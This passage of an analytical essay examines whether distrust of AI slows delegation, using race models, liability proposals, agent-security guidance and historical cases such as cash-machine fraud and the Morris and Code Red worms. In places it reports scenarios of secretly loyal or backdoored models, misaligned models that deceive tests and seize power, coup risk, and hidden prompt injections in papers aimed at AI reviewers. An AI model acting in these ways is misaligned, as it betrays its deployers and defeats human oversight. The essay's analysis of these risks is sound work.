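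Safer technology can also lead states to take more risk. In one of the paper's numerical examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If the most powerful version available to a state has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither side has to deploy anything until the laggard catches up or the leader masters the technology. If the laggard catches up, both sides use the weaker version. But if the chance of disaster falls below about 17%, both sides deploy their most powerful version from the start. Given the example's other numbers, an improvement from 21% to 16% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. This modest safety improvement leaves both states worse off because it removes enough of the distrust of the technology that was restraining them. Further improvements from that point make the race safer.

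Stafford and colleagues also note that President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case a communications breakdown kept them from reaching him. Eisenhower knew this raised the risk that a subordinate would foolishly start a nuclear war. He gave the authority to officers, not machines, but the episode weakens the claim that leaders will always keep the decision to use nuclear weapons to themselves.

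### Why a shared loss may not deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the risk of disaster, however large, need not stop a race if the disaster would be a shared loss, meaning harm that falls on everyone, whoever deployed the system. Tan, a finance researcher, considers a race between the United States and China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

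In Tan's model, the first of two rivals to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and yields a prize *V*, of which the second rival gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each side *D*. The two payoffs are

first = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A rival deploys when going first is worth more than coming second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so going first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π]. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the decision, and its probability matters only because a failed AI yields no prize.

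Suppose the prize is 100, the winner takes all of it, deployment costs nothing and the chance of disaster is 20%.

| | Disaster costs each side 1,000 | Disaster costs each side 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying first | −120 | −1,920 |
| Coming second | −200 | −2,000 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 80 | 80 |
| Neither side deploys | 0 | 0 |

Deploying first has a negative expected value in both columns, but it still beats coming second by 80, the expected value of the prize. A deployer with no rival would accept a 20% risk of losing 1,000 only for a prize above 250. Tan calls the range in which rivals deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region". Here the region covers every prize up to 250. A loss of 10,000 would extend it to 2,500, so a worse disaster makes the region larger. A planner who cared about both sides would count the loss twice and wait for a prize of 500,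 even if the loss were only 1,000.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. Holding back is worth about 0 instead of −200, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for general readers, places the United States and China in the suicide region, where each knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid that the other will get it first. As evidence, Tan points out that both countries sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of catastrophe. But governments that did not believe the warnings would also have sped up.

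Distrust of the rival's AI strengthens the incentive to deploy first. Suppose one side puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it deploys and 20% if its rival does. Going first is then worth −10 and coming second −200, so the advantage of going first is 190 instead of 80. Tan calls the extra incentive the saviour premium and finds it in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified joining the race by saying that others would handle the technology worse. The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so if the rival is sure to deploy, those who most fear a catastrophe and think they would handle AI more safely have the strongest reason to hurry.

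### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan's remedies follow from the two payoffs. The first is a penalty for causing a disaster, which only the side that deploys would face. It appears only in the payoff for going first, so it does not cancel out. Tan shows that a penalty of twice the loss to each side, or 2,000 in the example, brings the competitive decision into line with the planner's. The deployer would then wait for a prize of 500.

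Since nobody could collect such a penalty after a global catastrophe, Tan proposes that developers put up the money beforehand, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. This rule is harsher than the one in the equations, where the deployer pays only if its AI fails. In the example, a guaranteed forfeit of 80 would be enough to cancel the advantage of going first, whereas a penalty that applies only after a failure would have to be 400.

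Tan concedes that no company or country could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends the rule mainly for disasters that people would survive. A government could impose the rule on companies under its own laws. It is much less clear who would impose it on the United States and China, the two rivals Tan has in mind.

The second remedy is to share the prize. If both sides get half, neither gains by going first. Tan calculates that the second side needs a share of (1 − π)*D*/[*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*], which is close to half whenever the expected harm from a disaster is large compared with the cost of deployment. The two sides would share through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the profits of advanced AI. But Tan also assumes that the winner of the race could dominate the loser completely, and a country that strong could ignore a promise to share.

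Tan expects inspections to help only for a while. A country that can see its rival is years from deployment has no need to rush. But if it learns that the rival is about to deploy, it has a reason to launch an unfinished system first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing.

### If the rival might hold back

Tan compares going first with coming second, which is the right comparison only if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might hold back, waiting might end with nobody deploying, an outcome worth 0. Let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if given the time. In the example, waiting is worth −200*r* and deploying first is worth −120, so preemption is better only if *r* is above 60%.

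The size of the disaster now matters a great deal. If each side would lose 10,000, preemption is worthwhile only when the probability that the rival will deploy exceeds 96%. Greater doubt about the AI also raises the threshold, which is 85% when the loss is 1,000 and the chance of disaster is 40%. A shared loss can therefore deter someone who is merely worried that the rival will deploy, though not someone who regards it as inevitable.

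Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default. Tan contrasts this with a RAND model in which rivals choose beforehand whether to race and can restrain each other. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the opposite point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), arguing that a country that expects its rival to go slowly may prefer to go slowly too. He adds that assuming a race is inevitable can bring it about. This happens in the example, where each side should deploy if it is sure that the other will.

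The threshold is easier to reach when there are more rivals. If nine others could deploy, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 61%. The threshold is also lower for a side that believes its system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its system is half as risky, it should preempt when *r* is above 5%. A loss of 10,000 raises that side's threshold to about 46%, and no loss, however large, raises it above 50%.

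Warning shots are failures serious enough to reveal a danger but not to cause the catastrophe feared. In one of Tan's examples, an AI system cuts off power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Tan expects such an event to change little by itself, because it only raises each side's estimate of a loss that cancels out. If each side thinks itself safer than the other, Tan expects the event to speed up the race. Tan thinks a warning shot would slow the race only by leading governments to adopt liability or prize-sharing.

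If each side is unsure whether the other will deploy, though, a warning shot can restrain both even without new rules. It raises the estimated loss, so each side needs more confidence before preempting. It may also lead each side to expect more caution from the other. Tan's prediction is most plausible where the rivals distrust each other so much that neither would believe the other had slowed down.

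### Losses that fall on the deployer

Tan needs a regulator to create a penalty that falls only on the deployer, but some failures harm only the deployer without a regulator's involvement. If an army's drones stop working when an enemy sends a hidden signal, the army suffers and its enemy benefits. Harm that falls on whoever deployed the failed system is a private loss. Unlike a shared loss, it enters only one of Tan's payoffs.

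Suppose that after a failure in the example, the deployer alone loses a further amount *P* on top of the shared 1,000. Going first is then worth −120 − 0.2*P*, which is worse than coming second if *P* is above 400. A large enough private loss can therefore deter a deployer even if its rival is certain to deploy, while a shared loss of any size cannot. This suggests that fear of betrayal by its own system should restrain a deployer more than fear of a common catastrophe.

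Compromised models fit this pattern best, because whoever altered the model usually wants to harm its owner or gain at the owner's expense. Misaligned models can cause private or shared losses. A coding agent that wrecks its user's files causes a private loss, while one that escapes and attacks computers worldwide causes a largely shared one.

The private loss needed to deter a deployer from delegating depends on the odds of failure and the stakes. With a prize of 100, the loss must exceed 400 if the deployer puts the chance of failure at 20%, and 9,900 if the deployer puts it at 1%. If a rival's success would also cost the loser 100, as a military defeat might, the figure at 20% rises from 400 to 800. If the second side could still get 30% of the prize, the figure falls from 400 to 160. Distrust should therefore deter delegation least in wartime, when coming second is ruinous, and among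 deployers who think sabotage unlikely. It should be a much stronger deterrent in ordinary business, where a company that lets its agents work unsupervised a year later than its competitors usually still has customers.

A state may act recklessly even when it alone would bear the harm. In an extension of their model, Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster harms only the state that causes it. A state then has no reason to move early to stop its rival from causing a disaster, but it still wants to win. They again find that states desperate to catch up gamble, and that safer technology can lead to more risk. During the Second World War, the US military kept flying despite fatal accidents because losing the war would have been worse. As an example of a mainly private harm, Stafford and colleagues mention that more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil during the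 war, while the military was rapidly modernising its aircraft.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the idea of private loss to superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Those who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that it could defeat a superpower's armed forces. The paper argues that a system this strong would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. It adds that only very rapid progress would give one country such a lead, and that this is also when loss of control is most likely. These arguments give a state good reason to fear its own system but less reason to let a rival go first, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would presumably threaten both countries, and much of the loss would therefore be shared.

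The size of the prize is also disputed. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain for itself, underestimate the risks and neglect the alternatives. In Tan's model, a smaller prize weakens the competitive incentive that offsets a private loss. If the prize in the example were 25 instead of 100, a private loss of 100 would be enough to deter.

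### Why cautious militaries might rush

A loss to an organisation deters its decision-makers only if they care about it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the risk that a few people could use AI to seize power. In one case it describes, fully autonomous weapons that obeyed one leader would be a grave danger to the state, but that leader might welcome them. As the formal commander of the armed forces, a head of state has the authority to press for such weapons and a respectable argument for doing so.

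Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious about autonomous weapons and to test them carefully, but also expects competition to erode this caution. Its main reason is that once millions of AI researchers, each more capable than a person, are working on weapons, military technology could advance so quickly that a force that paused to vet its systems would fall behind. Superiors could easily dismiss officers who objected that rushed deployment made a coup more likely, because that danger would be speculative while the enemy was visible.

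Crises would add to the pressure. A government that thinks it faces an existential threat may regard poorly vetted weapons as the lesser evil, and other institutions would have less time to scrutinise the decision. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads a military to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority when they conflict.

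Even if the armed forces insisted on testing, it might not stop a secretly loyal system. One company could be so far ahead that nobody else had the expertise to check its models. Long before the armed forces became involved, someone could also have planted the loyalty in an earlier model that the company used to build the military one. A military wouldn't have to automate everything to be at risk, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

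This is a forecast about systems well beyond those of 2025, and Forethought supports it with reasoning and invented scenarios, not with records of what armed forces have bought. Its argument about crises is more persuasive than its argument about speed, because it doesn't depend on superhuman researchers, only on a government fearing defeat more than a faulty weapon. The argument about speed depends on rivals turning research into working weapons almost as quickly as AI produces it. If factories and training take years, there is more time for vetting.

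### Why anyone would deploy a system they distrust

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Carlsmith accepts in his earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), that unsafe products are usually bad business. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

Carlsmith therefore does not expect anyone to deploy obviously misaligned AI, but worries about systems that perform very well in tests and might later seek power for themselves. Carlsmith compares them to chimpanzees that a laboratory has genetically engineered to be cleverer than people, and that cooperate in return for food and entertainment. If a pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could design a vaccine, the pressure to use them would be intense. They could also help people win elections and make fortunes, and those who refused their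 help would lose to those who accepted it. With each use the chimpanzees would gain influence outside the laboratory, even if their keepers distrusted them throughout.

Someone in that position has several reasons to go ahead. The benefits may arrive before the trouble. The deployer may think it can contain any misbehaviour, or that trouble will be rare. One more deployment may add little to a risk that everyone already faces, just as one more car adds little to climate change. And some people have always been willing to risk their lives for power, glory or victory in war, so even the prospect of death would not stop everyone.

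Having more developers makes the problem worse, because the least worried one effectively decides for the rest. Among many developers, some will be overconfident about their own system or have more to gain from taking a risk. If they get ahead by spending less on safety, the others must either copy them or leave the most powerful systems in the hands of the least careful. Copying them pressures the first group to take even greater risks.

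Misaligned models could also remove people's distrust by deceiving them. The most capable ones would be the best at behaving well in tests, and people would then deploy them faster because they trusted evidence that the models had produced to win their trust. In models of an AI race, by contrast, the players know the danger and deploy anyway.

Carlsmith sees limits to such reasoning. Drug companies also gain by being first to market, yet they have not abandoned safety, possibly because regulators, courts and customers hold them to a minimum standard. For Carlsmith, whether AI developers will face a similar minimum is an empirical question that abstract models of races cannot answer.

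## The case that distrust changes how autonomy is delegated, more than how fast

On a third view, distrust mainly affects which model deployers choose and on what terms, and it can either slow or speed delegation. Besides holding back or handing over control anyway, as in the arguments above, most deployers that doubt a model can buy from a different developer, use one model to check another, limit what the model can do, or try it on a small scale. They also have to compare the model with the people who would otherwise do the work, whom they may trust even less.

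### Switching suppliers and cross-checking

Anyone who uses a model has to trust its supplier to some extent. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that the risk is greatest when the model runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier can change it at any time and could make it treat particular customers differently. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps its data away from the supplier and can test a model that the supplier can't change. But nobody can tell by looking at a model's parameters whether its developer designed it to misbehave.

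A buyer that doubts one supplier can delegate as much as before by moving to one it trusts more, but such a supplier is not always easy to find. In July 2026, according to Rescorla, the most capable models were available only from their developers, and the best open-weight models were Chinese. A buyer that distrusted both those developers and the Chinese models had to settle for a weaker model.

A government agency that buys from several AI developers doesn't have to trust any one of them completely. In August 2025 the US government's purchasing agency signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*. An agency with several suppliers could have one company's model check another's work.

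Banerjee argues that such checks are more useful against secret loyalties than against misalignment. Somebody has to plant a secret loyalty, and is unlikely to manage it at every leading developer. If Claude had one, ChatGPT and Gemini probably would not share it, and giving all three the same problem might expose the difference. Misalignment is more likely to affect every developer. They will all fail to align their models if alignment is very hard and all succeed if it is easy, so one developer's sound model is likely to be available to check another's misaligned one only if the difficulty lies somewhere in between.

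In the earlier example, with a gain of 10, a possible loss of 100 and a 5% chance of compromise, delegating at once was worth 4.5 and waiting was worth 8.55. Suppose that a second model now checks every action and, if it is sound, blocks the harmful ones at no cost. The deployer then loses 100 only if both models fail. If *s* is the chance that the second fails when the first does, delegating at once is worth 9.5 − 5*s*.

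If the two models fail independently, *s* is 5% and delegating at once is worth 9.25, more than waiting. The deployer would accept a pair of models that each had a 27% chance of being compromised, but would reject a single model above 9%. The check adds nothing if the models always fail together, and waiting becomes better again once *s* exceeds 19%.

Models from different developers can share a weakness because they learn from the same material. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) notes that an attacker who corrupts Wikipedia or a popular public dataset can affect many models without breaking into any company. People who rely on the same sources may not notice the error either. Forethought argues that buying weapons from several manufacturers would not help if the manufacturers all used one developer's AI to design them. Cross-checking also requires developers of similar ability,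 and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead.

### Limited permissions and gradual expansion

Deployers can also keep a model they distrust and restrict what it can do. Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage.

On 1 May the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance on AI agents that it wrote with the US National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Each agent should have only the privileges its task requires and should be unable to alter the logs of its actions. Several agents should have to agree before one of them takes a moderate-stakes action, and high-stakes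 actions should need a person's approval as well. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need that approval.

The agencies write that gaps in current testing methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an AI agent's security reliably. Yet they don't tell organisations to wait for better tests. They recommend starting with a narrow task, giving the agent more access and autonomy as evidence accumulates, and taking some of it back after failures. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended starting with lower-risk uses and encouraged organisations to continue adopting AI.

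Safeguards of this kind can lead to more autonomy because they reduce the harm a mistake can do. Suppose backups and spending limits cut the loss from a compromised model in the example from 100 to 10. Delegating at once is then worth 9, which is again better than waiting. The deployer would also accept any model with less than an even chance of being compromised. At that limit, the expected loss from compromise would be 5, the same as with the more trustworthy model and no safeguards. Stafford and colleagues found a more extreme version of this effect among rival states, where safer technology could raise the total risk.

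A company that can undo an agent's actions also has less reason to approve each one beforehand. It may therefore start reviewing them afterward instead, even if it doesn't trust the agent any more.

An agent's permissions can grow faster than the evidence that it can be trusted with them. The agencies describe an imaginary organisation that lets an agent handle procurement. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's work. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The organisation's safeguards on paper give its staff too much confidence.

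Limits on an agent's actions also do little to prevent bad advice. Rescorla discusses prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. In 2025 a researcher found 18 scientific papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive review. A journal could prevent its reviewing agent from sending emails or deleting files, but the agent could still recommend a bad paper. Restricted permissions therefore justify delegating routine tasks with visible results more than they justify delegating judgement.

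### Small trials, and letting others go first

Some doubts can be settled only through use, as Pindyck showed, and a small early trial is one way to do that. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares a firm's options of deploying AI fully now, waiting, or running a pilot. A firm that deploys fully now pays the whole cost and may be partly stuck with today's technology. If it waits, it can see how AI develops before deciding. A pilot also leaves the decision open, and the firm learns how to use AI better for a small cost.

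Suppose full deployment costs 20 and today's AI earns 10 a year. Next year's AI will earn 20 on average, but a firm that deploys now will get only 35% of the improvement. A pilot costs 1, earns nothing this year and raises next year's earnings by 20%. If we count only these two years and ignore interest, Tewari's model gives these values.

| Earnings from next year's AI | Deploy now | Run a pilot | Wait |
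|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for certain | 3.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 15 or 25, equally likely | 3.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 or 30, equally likely | 3.5 | 7 | 5 |

As in Pindyck's factory example, uncertainty makes waiting more valuable but does not change the value of committing now. It also makes the pilot more valuable, because the firm can still stay out afterwards. The pilot is better than waiting only if its lessons are worth more than it costs, so in the last row, a pilot that cost more than 3 would be worse than waiting.

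Greater uncertainty therefore leads this firm to try AI now but postpone full deployment. Whether uncertainty has slowed delegation depends on whether we measure the date of first use or the breadth of use. The uncertainty Tewari studies is about how useful future AI will be, which includes its reliability but not the possibility of sabotage.

Gans (2024) goes further, arguing in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that doubt can justify adopting AI widely. In Gans's model, a regulator discovers harms only through real use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose that AI brings society a gain of 10 a year if it is harmless and a loss of 100 a year if it is harmful, and that next year's gains and losses count for 10% less than this year's. A regulator that could learn nothing from use should allow AI only if the chance of harm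 is below 9%. If a year of full use would reveal any harm, and the regulator could then withdraw the AI, the limit rises to 16%.

A small trial is not the best choice in that case, because it would probably miss the harm. When adoption is irreversible, the regulator in the model should allow full adoption at once only if the chance of harm is below 5%, and should start with partial adoption if it is between 5% and about 11%.

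Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt such technologies gradually while it learns about their risks. Gans traces his disagreement with them to their assumption that this knowledge comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. His argument applies fairly well to ordinary errors, which show up in use, but poorly to backdoors and secret loyalties, which can stay hidden through years of normal use.

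Even when a trial would settle the question, each firm may prefer to let another run it. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, study investors who each have some private information. Because an investor's decision reveals what that investor knows, everyone has a reason to wait and watch the others. The resulting delay leaves the group worse off than it needs to be.

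A simpler example shows how the problem can grow with the number of firms. Suppose a trial costs 4, and everyone sees the result, which is worth 10 to each firm. A firm gains 6 by running the trial itself, so it should leave the trial to others if the chance that one of them will run it is more than 60%. With two firms, in equilibrium each runs the trial 60% of the time, so neither runs it 16% of the time. With ten firms, each runs it only about 10% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 36%.

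For example, an oil company exploring in British waters can drill now or wait to learn from its competitors' wells. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* estimates that removing the incentive to wait would raise the industry's surplus by 52%.

Competition can reverse the incentive. Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, model two firms in which the first to invest gains a larger market share and the second learns from the first one's experience. The firms either race to invest first or wait for each other. With AI agents, firms are most likely to wait for each other when they are unsure about a model that many of them could buy, since one customer's discovery of a backdoor would help them all. They are less likely to do so when they are unsure how well an agent will work with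 their own software.

### When leaders trust people less than machines

A leader who refuses to delegate to AI usually has to delegate to people instead, and they may not do what the leader wants. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that AI could give officials in the US executive branch a way to solve it, making abuses of power easier to commit and harder to detect.

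Forethought points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and that people's reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on power. AI systems loyal to a single leader would remove that check. In one Forethought scenario, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and requires it to put presidential instructions first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the president still replaces staff with AI.

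This complicates the argument that leaders will refuse to delegate because they want to keep control. A president who would never let a machine decide whether to attack might welcome machines that carry out the order without question. The wish for control could therefore keep that decision in human hands while speeding up automation lower in the chain of command.

The leader would still have to be sure that the AI was loyal. Suppose a human army has 100 units, and each has a 5% chance of refusing an order, independently of the others. On average five units will refuse, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than one in a million. Now suppose all the units run on one AI model, which has a 1% chance of secretly serving someone else. The average number of disobedient units falls from five to one, but there is a 1% chance that the whole army turns on its leader. A leader would prefer the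 machines if the main worry were everyday disobedience, but might prefer the soldiers if it were a coup.

Forethought gives several reasons why AI might not be as obedient as a leader expects. Its developer could have made it secretly loyal to the developer, hackers could take control of it, or it could be misaligned and seize power for itself. Forethought also expects close scrutiny of AI in government and the armed forces, and pressure to make it obey the law, not just the leader. Forethought explains why a leader who distrusts people might automate, but it doesn't show how often leaders will do so.

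Testing may not provide much protection against such a leader. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, every US institution able to evaluate the most advanced models belongs to the executive branch. These institutions have good reason to check models for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but not for loyalty to the executive itself. The foundation therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the president's control, possibly within the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress.

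## Who pays when an insecure technology fails

The deployers in these arguments bear at least some of the damage when their systems fail, but many real deployers can leave most of it to others. In models of a race, a private loss can deter a deployer when a shared loss would not, but computing has a long record of failures that mainly hurt customers, or strangers who had no say. If deployers are cautious because of their own possible losses, distrust should slow adoption where adopters bear the losses from failure and have little effect where others do. Cash machines, personal computers, the early internet and payment cards can test this, because people adopted all of them despite known weaknesses.

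The effect could be strong. In the running example, deployment has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. If the deployer bears only a share *k* of that loss, deploying at once is worth 9.5 − 5*k* to it. Waiting to learn whether the model is sound is still worth 8.55, so the deployer does better to wait only if it bears more than 19% of the loss.

| Share of the loss the deployer bears | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting | Highest chance of compromise it would accept if it had to choose now or never |
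|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5 | 8.55 | 9% |
| Half | 7 | 8.55 | 17% |
| A tenth | 9 | 8.55 | 50% |

A deployer that bears a tenth of the loss should go ahead at once, even if it distrusts the model as much as a deployer that bears all of the loss.

### Why insecure products sell

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity has at least as much to do with bad incentives as with bad engineering.

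Software markets tend toward one dominant firm. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, costs a lot to write but almost nothing to copy, and is expensive to leave once customers have built their work around it. A firm that enters early may therefore keep the market, while one that spends another year on security may lose its customers. Anderson thinks it is rational in such a market to release products early and fix them a few versions later, a practice for which critics mocked Microsoft.

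Security can also deter the outside developers a new platform needs, because strict access controls make their programs harder to write. Windows NT had such controls, but they often made no difference because most programs ran with administrator privileges. Organisations that give AI agents more access than the agents' tasks require are similarly trading security for convenience.

Buyers can't easily punish any of this, because they can't see how secure a product is. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they first offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, the price falls to $1,000. The buyers' distrust drives out the good cars but doesn't stop the bad ones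 from selling.

Independent testing should help, but much depends on who pays the tester. Under an older American scheme, the government tested products it meant to use itself. Under its international successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor picks and pays the laboratory, so it has a reason to look for a lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the newer scheme and found none of them satisfactory.

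Even honest testing leaves a lot undiscovered. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which shows up on average once in a billion hours of use. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, which is 1% of the total, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is also only 1%. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10%, but these figures don't follow from its assumptions, and the correct ones favour the attacker even more.)

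Finally, much of the harm falls on outsiders. In early 2000, attackers used hijacked computers to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian remarked that people might pay $100 to protect their own computers but would hardly pay $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon. Varian wanted the operators of the networks where the traffic originated to bear the cost, since they could press their customers to install protection.

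### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

Banks in different countries ran much the same cash machines under different rules about who paid for fraud. In the United States, Dorothy Judd disputed withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account. The judge ruled that Citibank could not declare its systems infallible, because no customer could prove otherwise. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove that the customer was cheating, as Anderson recounts in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*.

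In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks told people who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* describes a policeman who came home from holiday to find six withdrawals, totalling £460, that he did not remember making. When he complained, the bank had him prosecuted for attempted fraud. The court convicted him even though it emerged at the trial that the bank had no security management, changed its live software as often as twice a week, and had not investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions.

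Although American banks paid for the fraud, they spent less on security than British banks. They also suffered much less fraud. British banks bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software and put cameras on machines in risky areas such as New York and Los Angeles. Anderson argues that British banks bought the hardware mainly to point to it when customers disputed a withdrawal. British bankers also predicted a huge number of false claims if they had to give refunds, but such claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

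Because British banks did not pay for failures, they also learned less about them. In June 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million daily cash-machine transactions, or one in 1.5 million. Hundreds of customers were suing, and under that pressure the official figure rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson guessed that the true rate was about one in 10,000. Branch staff had been sending complainants away, and without central records of complaints the banks could not spot patterns of fraud. A deployer in this position may not even distrust its own system, because it never hears about the failures.

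Anderson advised the customers in the lawsuit, so he was not a neutral observer, and he gives few figures for total fraud. The comparison is good evidence that liability makes deployers more careful, but much weaker evidence that it slows adoption, because American banks paid for failures and installed the machines anyway. Anderson does not compare how quickly the two countries installed them. But the losses seem to have been small enough for American banks to treat them as a running cost, and a private loss of that size would not delay adoption for long.

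### The Morris worm

The early internet had no central owner to bear the cost of an attack. Each university or laboratory looked after its own computers, and often a researcher managed them part-time. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. It got in by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using a convenience feature that let users move between trusted computers without a password.

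In most accounts, the worm infected 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces this number to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a rate that somebody then applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the total at 1,000 to 3,000 and losses at $100,000 to $10 million. The worm damaged no files. Programmers at Berkeley posted repairs for both flaws by the following night, and most sites were clean within two days. Experts told GAO that a slightly different program could have erased files or altered them unnoticed for weeks.

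The sites lost staff time, while the companies that sold them the software lost very little. More than a month later, several of those companies had reportedly not supplied fixes.

If the worm frightened anyone away from the internet, the effect is too small to see in the number of connected computers. *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992) counted 56,000 in October 1988, just before the attack, 80,000 in January 1989, 159,000 in October 1989 and 313,000 in October 1990. These are minimum counts, and Lottor's program could not collect complete data until about 1988, so a comparison with growth before the worm is unreliable. Growth might have been even faster without the worm, but the count nearly tripled between October 1988 and October 1989, so distrust did not slow it much.

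### The worms of 2001

By 2001 companies were selling goods and handling payments over the internet, so they had much more to lose. Many ran their websites on IIS, Microsoft's web server software. On 18 June a security company disclosed a flaw in IIS. Microsoft released a repair eight days later, but many users did not install it. Moore, Shannon and Brown report in *Code-Red* that on 19 July a worm called Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. They put the cost of Code Red and its successors at more than $2.6 billion. The victims were mainly home users and small businesses, though large corporations got most of the attention.

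A second worm, Nimda, followed in September. Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001) reported that the research firm Gartner had advised companies hit by both worms to look at alternatives to IIS immediately. In this case, distrust of IIS was public and specific, the companies using it bore part of the loss, and a free rival, Apache, already ran most of the web.

Few site owners switched from IIS to another server after the worms. Prettejohn (2001) found in the *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey* that 131,417 sites had switched, most of them to Apache. That was about 1.5% of the sites on IIS, and the total number of IIS sites still rose that month, from 8.9 million to 9.6 million. Some owners took their sites offline instead. MCPmag's *Netcraft* (2001) reported that about 150,000 IIS sites on 80,000 internet addresses had disappeared after the worms, while only about 2,000 addresses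 had switched to a competitor. Over the year, the share of active sites running IIS changed little, according to Netcraft (2001), which runs these surveys.

Most owners kept their software and repaired it. Among secure IIS sites that Netcraft tested for the first time, the share vulnerable to Code Red fell from 35% in July to 2% in August. Netcraft said in its November survey that sites made repairs because Code Red had been too disruptive for them to keep ignoring security, and because Microsoft had made repairs easier by bundling many of them together. But in October, about one in ten of the tested sites still had a hidden entry point through which attackers could run commands.

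This fits Anderson's point about the cost of switching and supports the view that distrust mainly changes the safeguards people use. A site owner could remove most of the immediate danger with one free download, whereas moving to Apache might mean rebuilding the site.

The growth of the web did slow in 2001. Netcraft blamed the worms for some erratic months but put more weight on the collapse of internet companies and online advertising. Speculators were also abandoning web addresses they had bought in 1999. The number of sites handling encrypted transactions, where a break-in would do the most harm, grew by about 37% over the year.

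### What Microsoft stopped, spent and changed

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all staff a memo telling them to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when they had to choose. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the full memo and mocked it, noting that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation to make a simple change to its email program.

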